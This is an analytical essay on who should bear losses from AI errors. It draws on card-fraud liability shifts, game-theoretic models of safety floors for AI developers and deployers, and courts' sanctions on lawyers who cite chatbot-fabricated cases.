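*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) estimates from a survey of card networks that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Visa reported that the value of counterfeit fraud fell 87% between September 2015 and March 2019 at shops that had upgraded, and 62% across all shops. The 62% figure is the better guide because some criminals presumably moved from upgraded shops to the others.

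Longer-running data on debit cards are much less encouraging. Hayashi calculated that counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person purchases in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 in 2021. Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026) put the rate at 8.0 for 2023. On the smaller networks that traditionally use a PIN, the rate fell from 3.2 in 2015 to 2.2 in 2023.

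Visa's figures and Hayashi's can both be right. Visa compared two single months and included credit cards, while Hayashi's figures cover only debit cards from large banks and rely on an estimate of the in-person share of those banks' business. Fraud may also have fallen at first and then risen again, possibly because criminals learned to make counterfeit cards with deliberately broken chips, so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. The issuer generally pays for that kind of fraud, so the shop has little reason to refuse the card.

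Chips can reduce counterfeit fraud further. In Australia and France, the counterfeit rate in 2021 was around 0.1 basis points. Many countries also require a PIN with the chip, which stops most thieves from using a stolen card. American credit cards and Visa-type debit cards generally don't require one, and the rate of fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on Visa-type networks tripled between 2015 and 2023.

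The rule clearly moved losses from banks to shops but was less successful at eliminating them. It did not cause all of the increase in shops' losses, since in-person fraud losses at petrol stations roughly quadrupled while the stations were still exempt, perhaps because criminals were exploiting the magnetic stripe before the exemption ended. By 2021, on the Visa-type debit networks, shops were losing 7.9 basis points to in-person fraud and issuers were losing 4.3.

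According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, a report on large debit card issuers, cardholders' share of all fraud losses also rose, from under 1.8% in 2011 to 21.8% in 2023. It rose especially sharply for counterfeit fraud, even though customers can do very little to stop anyone copying a card. Hayashi suggests that banks may have tightened their conditions for refunds or that customers may be reporting fraud later, but nobody has established the cause.

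### Fraud online

A chip doesn't prevent fraud when the buyer types in a card number. Fraud in these remote purchases rose from $3.40 billion in 2015 to $4.57 billion in 2016, according to Gerdes and colleagues, which more than offset the fall in in-store fraud. By 2023, remote fraud accounted for 54.3% of fraud losses on the debit cards covered by the Federal Reserve's report, compared with 17.5% for counterfeit cards.

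Chips may not explain the shift to online fraud that the Federal Reserve describes, because people were also buying more online and the fraud rate was already rising. In Hayashi (2025), *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, the remote fraud rate on Visa-type debit networks rose by more than 2 basis points in the two years before the change and by slightly less than 2 in the two years after it. Many other countries saw remote fraud jump when they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because fraud in shops was still fairly easy. If so, the United States avoided a surge in online fraud partly because its chip rules left so many gaps in shops.

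The networks have a similar rule for online purchases. The merchant generally pays for fraud, but the issuer pays if the merchant used 3D Secure, a system in which the buyer gives extra proof of identity, such as a one-time password. American merchants have used it much less than merchants in Britain or Australia. Avoiding liability may not be worthwhile if the extra step drives honest customers away.

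### Disputed cash withdrawals

Economists of computer security were discussing who should pay for bank fraud long before 2015. Their standard example comes from Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who studied cash machine withdrawals that customers denied making. According to his *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks instead insisted that their systems could not be at fault, and told customers that they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a relative.

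Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that this made British, Norwegian and Dutch banks careless and led to epidemics of fraud, while American banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. The comparison is weak because the paper gives no fraud rates for the countries alongside the claim. Anderson gathered his evidence from court cases, published literature, victims' statements and interviews with former bank staff and criminals while advising customers who were suing British banks. The countries also differed in their courts, banks and criminals.

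The moral hazard explanation also came after the observation. In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), Anderson reported that British banks had bought special hardware to protect PINs while most American banks made do with software, the reverse of what one would expect if liability leads to spending. Anderson thought at the time that British banks wanted the hardware so they could point to it in court. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson recalls still being puzzled in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard. Later figures don't settle the matter, because Britain had adopted chips and America had not by the time Sullivan, in *The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud* (2010), made a preliminary estimate that card fraud was higher in the United States than in several other countries.

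Anderson has stronger evidence that firms learn less about fraud when they do not have to pay for it. British banks sent complaining customers away and kept no central record of their complaints, so they could not see patterns of fraud. In 1992 a minister put the error rate at no more than one in 1.5 million transactions. Pressure from lawsuits raised the official figure in stages to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed that the true rate was nearer one in 10,000. The American rule also did not cause the surge in false claims that British bankers had predicted; dishonest claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year.

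### A security standard enforced by contract

Thieves can also steal card numbers in bulk from a shop's computers. Banks and other shops bear much of the loss from the resulting fraud, so the shop that could have prevented the theft has too little reason to spend money on security. To address this, the card networks first issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. It requires firms that handle card data to encrypt card numbers sent over public networks, restrict which staff can see them and test their systems regularly.

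The standard reaches shops through a chain of contracts. Visa's and Mastercard's rules bind the bank that handles a shop's card payments, and the bank's contract binds the shop. Large shops generally need a formal assessment, while small ones can usually fill in a questionnaire. After a breach, the network can charge the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the shop. The bank can also stop processing the shop's card payments, which would put many shops out of business. After hackers broke into the systems of the shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa collected about $13.3 million from Genesco's two banks, mostly to compensate card issuers. The banks recovered the money from Genesco, which sued Visa, arguing that the charges were unlawful penalties.

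Even with these penalties, compliance is patchy. Verizon, which sells assessments, reported that 27.9% of the organisations it checked in 2019 fully met the standard, down from 55.4% in 2016. Passing an assessment doesn't guarantee security either. The payment processor Heartland had passed one before the breach that, as Sullivan notes, exposed 130 million card records. Visa then removed Heartland from its list of compliant firms, and a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators can nearly always find a lapse after a breach.

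A chip terminal leaves a record at every purchase, but an assessor checks a company's security only at intervals, and someone can switch off a control the day after an assessment. AI audits and certificates have the same limitation.

### Could AI firms use a similar rule?

The chip rule depended on a precaution that both sides could verify. The payment record shows whether the terminal read the chip, so banks and shops don't have to argue about how careful the shop was. Some AI precautions could leave equally clear records. A developer could log whether a filter checked each reply, and a travel agency could log whether an employee approved each refund. Safety training is harder to verify, because a developer can prove that it did some but not that it did enough. A similar rule for AI would push firms towards precautions that are easy to log, which may not be the most useful ones.

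Shifting fraud losses also required a card network that could bind both issuers and shops without being either one. An AI developer can write liability rules into its own terms of service, but that is like letting issuers decide when shops should pay. Cloud companies that sell access to several developers' models are closer to a card network, since they have contracts with both developers and deployers. However, the largest also build models or own stakes in companies that do, and a developer that disliked their rules could sell directly to customers.

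Card firms can usually pay for fraud because each loss is small. Fraudulent purchases averaged $128 on PIN-based debit networks in 2023 and about half that on Visa-type networks. The processor takes the money from an account that the shop's sales already pass through. A developer could similarly add the cost of small chatbot errors to a deployer's monthly bill, or deduct it from the bill. This would not work for a rare disaster that cost more than the deployer owned.

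Finally, card fraud shows up as a sum of money on the customer's statement, and the customer has a strong reason to report it. For debit cards, federal rules limit the customer's share to $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, so most of the loss already falls on parties within the card system when the networks decide who should bear it. A traveller whom a chatbot wrongly promised a $200 refund also has a known loss and someone to complain to. A hotel whose cancellation policy a chatbot invented receives no statement showing what it lost. A network could decide whether the developer or the travel agency should pay the hotel, but only if the hotel had a way to make a claim.

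## A model of safety rules for developers and deployers

The chip rule gave both banks and shops a reason to act, but a safety rule for AI may bind only the developer or only the deployer. The other firm will still react to the rule, and may do less to make the AI safe.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to model how developers and deployers react to safety floors, the minimum levels of safety that a rule requires of a firm. A low floor that applies only to deployers can leave the final product less safe than no rule would, a result they call backfiring. Floors on both the developer and the deployer can make the product safer and raise both firms' profits.

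### How the game works

The game has one developer and one deployer, which the paper calls the generalist and the domain specialist. The developer could be a firm that builds a language model, and the deployer could be a travel agency that turns it into a booking assistant.

A regulator first announces the safety floors. The developer's floor applies to the model it hands over, and the deployer's floor applies to the finished product. Either can be zero. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. The developer decides how safe to make the model, and the deployer sees the result before deciding how much safety to add. The product then goes on sale. Either firm can abstain, and then both earn nothing, but a firm abstains only if every other choice would lose it money.

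In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to s₀, and the deployer raises it from s₀ to s₁. Buyers pay r for each unit of safety in the finished product. The developer receives a share δ of this revenue, between 0 and 1, and the deployer receives the rest. Their earnings are:

- Developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²
- Deployer: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

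Each line is the firm's revenue minus the cost of its own safety work. The numbers c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive that work is. Costs are quadratic, so doubling the safety work quadruples its cost.

The solution starts with the last move, which is the deployer's. Without a floor, the deployer adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) of safety, the point at which a little more would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue. If the product is still below a floor F, the deployer has to add enough to reach it. It will do so as long as it doesn't lose money, which requires the developer to have supplied at least F − √((1 − δ)rF/c₁).

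The developer can work this out in advance. If it doesn't abstain, it chooses the more profitable of two options. It can invest δr/(2c₀), the point at which a little more safety would cost it as much as it brings in, provided that this meets its own floor. Or it can invest just enough to meet its own floor and keep the deployer from abstaining.

### Without any rules

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. The developer then contributes 0.25 to the product's safety and the deployer adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and makes a profit of 0.1875.

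Both firms would earn more if each contributed 0.5. The product's safety would then be 1.0, and each firm would earn 0.25. Without rules, they make only three quarters of the profit available to them. The fraction is the same as in the earlier model of two-sided moral hazard with an equal split, because in both models each firm pays the full cost of its safety work and gets half the benefit. But in this game the deployer can see how safe the developer's model is. The firms still earn less than they could because their contract only divides the revenue and doesn't commit either of them to a level of safety.

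### A low floor for the deployer

Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The product already reaches 0.50, so the rule seems harmless.

Before the rule, a developer that invested nothing would have earned 0.125 instead of 0.1875, because the deployer would have added only its usual 0.25 and the product would have been half as safe. Under the rule, a deployer that receives a model with no safety work has to bring it up to 0.49 alone or give up the product. It complies because it receives 0.245 and spends 0.2401, which leaves it about 0.005.

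The developer therefore invests nothing and earns 0.245. The deployer nearly doubles its safety work, but the extra 0.24 doesn't quite replace the 0.25 that the developer has withdrawn, so the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

A lower floor can do more damage. A developer that invests nothing receives half the value of a product that only just meets the floor. If the floor is above 0.375, this is more than the 0.1875 it would receive without the rule. Below that level, the rule has no effect. Just above 0.375, the developer's investment drops from 0.25 straight to zero, and the product is about a quarter less safe than it would be with no rule. Safety then rises with the floor, but stays below its no-rule level of 0.50 until the floor reaches 0.50.

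### Why this happens so widely

Theorem 3.1 in the paper covers every version of this game with quadratic costs in which the developer and deployer each receive some of the revenue. In each version, at least one safety floor on the deployer makes the product less safe, even though that floor is below the level of safety the firms would have reached without it.

A safety floor guarantees safety that the developer would otherwise have to provide itself. Without a floor, the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so the product loses one unit of safety for each unit the developer cuts. When the deployer is only just meeting a floor, it has to replace whatever the developer cuts.

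The developer gains from even a small cut in its safety investment. If the floor is 0.49 and the developer reduces its investment from 0.25 to 0.23, the product loses 0.01 of safety, instead of the 0.02 it would have lost without the rule. The developer's revenue falls by 0.005, but its costs fall by 0.0096. A floor set just below the unregulated level always lets the developer gain in this way, whatever the exact costs and shares. In this example, the developer gains even more by cutting its investment to zero.

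The range of harmful floors depends on how the firms divide the revenue. Floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire if the developer's share is 20%, and the range widens to about 0.30 to 0.50 if its share is 80%.

In the paper, the firms bargain over this share after they learn the rule. The paper's worked example also uses a floor of 0.49, and assumes that the firms choose the share that maximises their combined earnings. Without a rule, they would split the revenue equally. With the rule, the developer gets 87.75%. With so small a share, the deployer would withdraw if it had to do all the safety work, so the developer invests 0.245 and the deployer adds the other 0.245. The deployer just breaks even, and the product's safety is still 0.49.

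A real deployer might refuse a deal that left it with nothing. Under another standard rule, Nash bargaining, the firms choose the revenue share that maximises the product of their earnings. The developer then gets 25.5% of the revenue and invests nothing, and each firm earns about 0.125. Safety is again 0.49. Bargaining changes which firm invests and how much each earns, but in these examples it does not make the product safer.

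### Higher floors

A safety floor above the unregulated level cannot make the product less safe, as long as the firms keep offering it. If the product would have reached 0.50 without a rule and the floor is 0.60, any product that complies is safer than it would have been. With an equal split, a floor above 2.0 on the deployer makes both firms abandon the product.

The table compares several rules, with all cost and revenue parameters at 1 and an equal split.

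| Floor | Developer's safety work | Deployer's safety work | Product's safety | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.5, deployer 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

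A floor of 1.0 on the deployer alone produces as safe a product as floors on both firms. But the developer takes all the profit and supplies only enough safety to keep the deployer from leaving. If the deployer's costs then turn out slightly higher than the developer expected, the deployer abandons the product.

When a rule applies only to deployers, the developer earns the most if the floor is 1.125. It then earns about 0.42, more than twice what it earns without a rule, and the deployer earns nothing. A developer that campaigns for strict rules on deployers may therefore want safer products, or it may want deployers to pay for the safety.

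To avoid making a product less safe, a regulator who can bind only the deployer needs to know how safe the product would have been without the rule. This is harder when one safety floor covers many products. Laufer and colleagues give an example with one developer and three deployers in different lines of business, all under the same floor. The floor makes two of the three products less safe and lowers the total safety of all three.

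Setting a floor for the developer as well removes the problem if that floor is high enough. In the two-firm example, a developer floor of 0.25 would be enough, because the deployer adds 0.25 on its own and the product reaches 0.50. A developer floor of 0.1 would only narrow the range of deployer floors that backfire. The developer would do the minimum whenever the deployer's floor was above 0.395, and deployer floors between 0.395 and 0.50 would still backfire.

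### Floors on both firms

With safety floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1.0 on the finished product, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Both firms gain even though the rule only takes options away from them. They could get the same result without the rule by agreeing to contribute 0.5 each.

The deployer moves last, so it can break a promise after the developer has invested. Suppose both firms promise to contribute 0.5 and the developer keeps its promise. The deployer would earn 0.25 by keeping its own promise but 0.3125 by adding only 0.25 of safety, which would leave the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it doesn't invest the 0.5. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

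Because the deployer can't do less than the floors require, the promise is credible and the developer can invest without being exploited. This is why the paper describes regulation as a commitment device.

Theorem 3.2 extends this to any quadratic-cost game of this type in which both firms receive some revenue. There is always some small ε such that both firms gain if the rule sets the developer's floor ε above the developer's unregulated level and the product's floor 2ε above the product's unregulated level. Each firm then does ε more safety work. For example, if ε is 0.05, the floors are 0.30 and 0.60, and each firm earns 0.21.

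Suppose a firm already does as much safety work as is profitable. Doing a little more would cost it about as much as it brings in, so a rule requiring that work barely lowers its profit. But the other firm's extra work raises its revenue at no cost to it. As ε grows, the firm's own costs rise faster and the gain shrinks. In the example, the firms do best with floors of 0.5 and 1.0. At 0.75 and 1.5, they earn exactly what they would have earned without rules.

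Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. Such requests need a closer look, because a developer may prefer a rule that applies only to the deployer. In the table, the developer benefits from either rule, but it earns 0.414 when only the deployer has to meet a floor of 1.0, compared with 0.25 when both firms have floors.

The firms in this game would not need a regulator to commit them if they could write a contract requiring 0.5 from each and a court could enforce it. In a June 2025 revision of their paper, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that their result can be read to mean that simple revenue-sharing contracts are a poor choice here. The case for regulation is stronger if the regulator can check things that the firms can't, or if somebody outside the contract would be harmed.

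### When safety competes with performance

Buyers in the model have so far paid only for safety. In the fuller version of the game, they also pay for performance, and each firm decides how much to invest in both. With the same parameters as before, and no interaction between safety and performance, each firm earns a further 0.1875 from performance. A deployer facing a floor of 0.49 would then earn about 0.19 instead of almost nothing. The floor reduces the deployer's profit by a smaller proportion than before, but it still backfires.

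Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 of these games by computer, combining 507 pairs of floors with 98 ways of splitting the revenue. They then worked out which split the firms would choose under three bargaining rules. Under all three, some low floors on the deployer backfired and some combinations of floors benefited both firms. The firms' combined earnings were highest with floors of 0.5 and 1.0. All the games used the same costs and the same prices for safety and performance, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The theorems are better evidence of how general the result is.

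Making an AI product safer may make it worse in other ways. A filter that stops a travel chatbot from inventing refund policies may also block some correct answers. The model captures this with an extra term in the cost formula. If a firm invests a in performance and s in safety, its cost is a² + s² + 2kas when the other cost parameters are 1. Investing in one makes the other more expensive when k is positive and cheaper when k is negative.

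If k is zero, the product's safety without regulation is 0.50. If k is 0.5 for both firms, each contributes less to both qualities, and safety falls to 0.33. If k is −0.5, safety rises to 1.0.

The June 2025 version proves that some low safety floor on the deployer backfires as long as the conflict is mild enough for both firms to invest in both safety and performance without a rule. With the other parameters at 1, this requires k to be below 1. A stronger conflict makes free-riding less attractive to the developer. When the developer leaves more safety work to the deployer, the deployer finds it more expensive to improve performance and does less of it, which reduces the revenue the developer shares in. If the conflict is so strong that the firms invest only in performance, safety is already zero without a rule, so no rule can lower it.

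The proof that floors on both firms raise both firms' profits also requires that safety and performance neither conflict too strongly nor help each other too much. If they help each other a great deal, the market may already reward firms for providing both, and forcing each firm to do a little more safety work might not raise its profits. A floor could still be worthwhile for safety's sake.

Laufer and colleagues also varied k, the conflict between safety and performance, under different rules. When only the deployer had to meet a safety floor, the developer worked only on performance. As the conflict grew, the deployer gave up on performance and concentrated on meeting the floor. When only the developer had a floor and the conflict was severe, the developer supplied safety and the deployer supplied performance. Dividing the work this way saves money in the model because each firm avoids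 the extra cost of combining the two. A real travel agency couldn't take over safety training as easily as the deployer does in the model.

### How far to trust the model

Some laws bind only one layer of the AI supply chain, but nobody has used this game to estimate their effects. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, published in Fast Company Middle East after the paper appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Laufer says the model "is not a measure of any existing law". The model also doesn't show how to choose between liability, audits and taxes. It is useful because it identifies a way for a rule to fail, and whether this matters in a given market depends on several assumptions.

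One is that buyers pay more for a safer product. If they paid a fifth as much for safety as in the example, the unregulated level would be 0.10 and only floors between 0.075 and 0.10 would backfire. If they paid nothing, there would be no safety for a floor to displace. Myers's evidence on rented homes suggests this could easily happen, because rents did not detectably reflect fuel costs where tenants paid for heating. Backfiring is therefore mainly a danger in markets where buyers already pay more for safety. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers may test several models and pay extra for the one that makes the fewest mistakes, but a member of the public choosing a free app probably won't.

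The game also leaves out everyone except the two firms and their buyers. Harm to the hotel whose cancellation policy a chatbot invented would not appear in either firm's earnings. Suppose each unit of safety also spares outsiders a harm worth 1. The best outcome for everyone combined is then for each firm to contribute 1.0, for a total product safety of 2.0. Floors of 1.0 and 2.0 would leave both firms with no profit. The firms would prefer floors of 0.5 and 1.0, and they would be better off with no rules than with any pair above 0.75 and 1.5. Firms may therefore welcome regulation that solves their own coordination problem but oppose the stricter regulation that would protect outsiders.

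Competition between developers could prevent backfiring. A deployer left with 0.005 has a strong reason to look for another supplier. If a rival developer offered a model with 0.25 of safety work already done and the same revenue split, the deployer could easily meet the floor, and the two companies could earn 0.1875 each. This depends on how cheaply the deployer can switch models. Laufer and colleagues leave competition between developers to future research.

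Adding deployers doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the developer supplies two identical deployers that serve separate markets. Its safety work now benefits both products, so without rules it invests 0.50 instead of 0.25, and each product reaches a safety level of 0.75. But because it invests more, it can also save more by cutting back. If both deployers face the same floor, any floor between 0.50 and 0.75 backfires, a range twice as wide as with one deployer.

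*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) does model two competing deployers, but it studies consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, rather than safety. It finds that policies that push deployers to compete on price can have a similar side effect, reducing what deployers spend on improving the AI model. These policies therefore help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that encourage deployers to compete on quality always help consumers in the paper's economic model.

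Everyone in the game complies with the rule, because the penalties are strict and nobody escapes them. If the deployer could cheat, the worst case would be a developer that trusts the rule and invests nothing. A deployer that secretly ignored the floor of 0.49 would add only its usual 0.25, leaving the product half as safe as it would have been without the rule. The deployer has an incentive to cheat, since it earns 0.0625 by ignoring the rule and 0.005 by following it. The developer earns more by cutting back whenever it thinks the chance of compliance is above 8%, and it cuts further as that chance rises. At 50%, it would halve its investment to 0.125, and if the deployer then cheated, the product's safety would be 0.375.

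Perfect compliance also requires a way to measure safety. The model assumes the regulator can observe safety as a single number, both when the developer hands over the model and when the deployer puts the product on sale. Real regulators would have to rely on tests, logs and documents. If a deployer can satisfy the rule with a filter that does little good, the developer can still cut back on safety, and the loss of safety may be larger than the official measurements show.

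Finally, in the game, a unit of the developer's work is worth as much as a unit of the deployer's, and the deployer can't undo the developer's work. Neither is generally true of AI. A travel agency can keep its chatbot away from legal questions, but it can't retrain the model to understand them. Laufer and colleagues also mention evidence that adapting a model to improve its performance can weaken its safety training, especially when the deployer has the model's parameters. A developer could then meet its floor in full and still have much of its safety work undone before the product reached a customer, and a regulator that had tested only the developer's model would not notice.

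## Fabricated court citations: the user pays for the developer's errors

When a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, the court punishes the lawyer. The lawyer could have looked the case up, and the developer could have trained its model to invent fewer cases, but the developer pays almost nothing. The burden falls on the downstream side, as it does in Laufer's game when only the deployer has a safety floor. Here, though, the lawyer can't see how much work the developer has done. (A law firm counts as a deployer in the EU's narrower sense. A legal research company often stands between the firm and the developer, so it is simpler to call the lawyer the user.)

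The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that the lawyers cited at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, was not a party and paid nothing.

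### What lawyers pay

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In nearly all of them, a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. His database does not include fake citations that nobody noticed.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Only 158 of the lawyers' cases recorded a sum of money. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though some sums include legal fees as well as fines. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. In one case from June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each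 and barred them from practising before it for six months.

Using a specialised product doesn't excuse lawyers from checking citations. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool from Westlaw. According to AEI, an American think tank, the appeals court wrote that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use".

A developer could still lose customers if its errors became known, but Vaquill found that the database names the tool in only 117 of the 587 cases involving lawyers. In the others, a prospective buyer learns only that some AI product made an error.

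Fabricated citations also create work for people who never chose to use AI. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that when filers don't check their citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to. A court can order the filer to pay the other side's fees, but that doesn't compensate the court for its own time.

### Have the penalties led lawyers to check?

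For a long time they did not seem to. By Vaquill's count, American cases of fabricated citations involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in just over nine months of 2026. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court not to repeat the mistake and cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence.

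The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and Charlotin may still find more decisions from that period. Cases may not be falling in every country, though. A British tracker listed 76 suspected and confirmed cases on 3 September (Lee (2026), *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 on 28 October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), so it added nearly a quarter of its cases in those eight weeks.

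Lawyers were using AI more over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, errors per AI-assisted filing probably fell faster than the quarterly counts. Lawyers may be checking more, or models may be fabricating less. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, or how many of them a lawyer has checked, so the database cannot show which explanation is right.

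A typical fine gives lawyers little reason to check citations. Suppose checking a brief takes an hour that the lawyer could bill at $300. A $3,000 fine justifies that hour only if skipping the check carries more than a 10% chance of a fine. Suspension or public embarrassment can justify it at much lower odds. Double-checking can also use up the hours that AI saves, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), which tempts lawyers to skip it.

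Invented cases are easy to catch. Hicks describes a free tool that looks up a citation and shows whether the case exists. But checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it carefully. Fines for invented cases could therefore lead lawyers to confirm that every case exists without reading any of them.

### A model of hidden accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a formal model to examine whether the developer or the expert who uses the AI should pay for the harm it causes. The expert could be a doctor or an architect, but the argument applies equally well to a lawyer.

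The lawyer can settle a case, which is safe and has a payoff of zero, or go to trial, which is worth V. With probability q the case is a bad one. Going to trial then harms the client by H and costs the lawyer d in lost reputation. The events run in this order:

1. The developer chooses the AI's reliability, p, and a price. Reliability starts at a publicly known baseline, p₀, and the developer pays for any improvement. The lawyer cannot see the improvement.
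2. The lawyer decides whether to buy the AI.
3. The AI recommends trial or settlement. With probability p its information is sound and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and the recommendation is no better than a coin toss.
4. The lawyer can pay k to check the recommendation. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never raises a false alarm.
5. The lawyer settles or goes to trial. If the client suffers harm, the liability rule determines who pays.

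Under user liability, the lawyer pays. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the lawyer followed the AI's recommendation, and under conditional liability, only if the lawyer checked the recommendation before following it. The main analysis covers cases in which going to trial would be a mistake without further information, so the lawyer considers a trial only when the AI recommends one.

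User liability leads to efficient checking because the lawyer bears every consequence of the decision: the gain from a good trial, the harm from a bad one and the cost of the check. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy (Remark 3 in the paper). The price depends on how reliable the lawyer believes the AI to be. Secretly making the AI more reliable doesn't change that belief, so the developer would spend money without being able to charge more. The lawyer foresees this and pays only for baseline reliability. The same logic applies to the hidden filter in the earlier example.

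Developer liability restores some investment in reliability because errors now cost the developer money. Reliability affects the developer's damages only in bad cases, which are a fraction q of all cases. In those cases, removing a hallucination prevents a wrong recommendation half the time, because the coin toss would have been right the other half. Each unit of reliability therefore saves qH/2 in expected damages, and the developer invests until the next unit would cost that much (Lemma 1). If the lawyer checks, they catch a share m of the hallucinations, and the saving shrinks to (1 − m)qH/2.

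The developer still invests too little in reliability, because it ignores what extra reliability is worth to a lawyer who has already paid. The lawyer also has less reason to check the citations, because only their reputation is at stake.

### A worked example

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their model with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 30%, m = 80% and k = 0.2. Raising reliability by Δ costs the developer 5 × [Δ(1 + p₀)]². Without the AI, a lawyer who must pay for the harm settles, because a trial is worth 4 − 0.3 × 24 = −3.2 to that lawyer.

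Under user liability, the AI's reliability stays at its assumed baseline of 50%, and the lawyer checks every recommendation to go to trial. The client suffers harm if the case is bad (30%), the AI wrongly recommends trial (25%) and the check misses the error (20%), so the probability of harm is 1.5%. On average, good trials bring in 1.54, harmful ones lose 0.30 and checks cost 0.12, so the developer and the lawyer together earn 1.12.

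If the developer is liable, each unit of reliability saves it 0.3 × 20/2 = 3, so it raises reliability to 63%. But the lawyer stops checking, because even a trial based on a known hallucination would be worth 4 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.8 to the lawyer if the developer had to pay the client. The probability of harm rises to 5.5%, and combined profit falls to 0.99.

The same calculation gives the other rows of the table. The rows for conditional liability assume that a court can establish both that the lawyer checked and what the check found.

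| Baseline reliability | Who pays for harm | Final reliability | Lawyer checks? | Chance of harm | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lawyer | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 50% | Developer, if the lawyer checked | 53% | Yes | 1.4% | 1.19 |
| 80% | Lawyer | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 80% | Developer, if the lawyer checked | 82% | Yes | 0.5% | 2.10 |

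In this example, developer liability becomes more profitable than user liability at a baseline of about 65%, and at 80% it is the most profitable rule. Proposition 2 shows that, in general, user liability can be more profitable only when it gets the expert to check, and that above some baseline developer liability is always more profitable. As models improve, checking catches fewer errors, while the developer's extra investment still helps. A liability rule that suited the chatbots of 2023 may therefore be wrong for later ones.

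"Better" here means more profitable for the developer and the lawyer combined. The model assumes clients are fully compensated, so the more profitable result is also the best one for everyone combined. But the client is more likely to suffer harm under developer liability at both baselines. At 80%, developer liability is better because the lawyer saves the cost of checking and takes more good cases to trial. Checking sometimes exposes a hallucination that happened to be right, which leads the lawyer to settle a case worth fighting. If compensation is incomplete, as it surely is for a client who loses a home or custody of a child, the extra harm should count for more than it does in the table.

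### Proof of checking, and better checking

Conditional liability does well in the table, but it is hard for a court to apply. If lawyers can prove that they checked but hide what they found, those with little reputation at stake will check only to shift the blame, then go to trial whatever the result. At a baseline of 50%, combined profit then drops to 0.86, lower than under either simpler rule.

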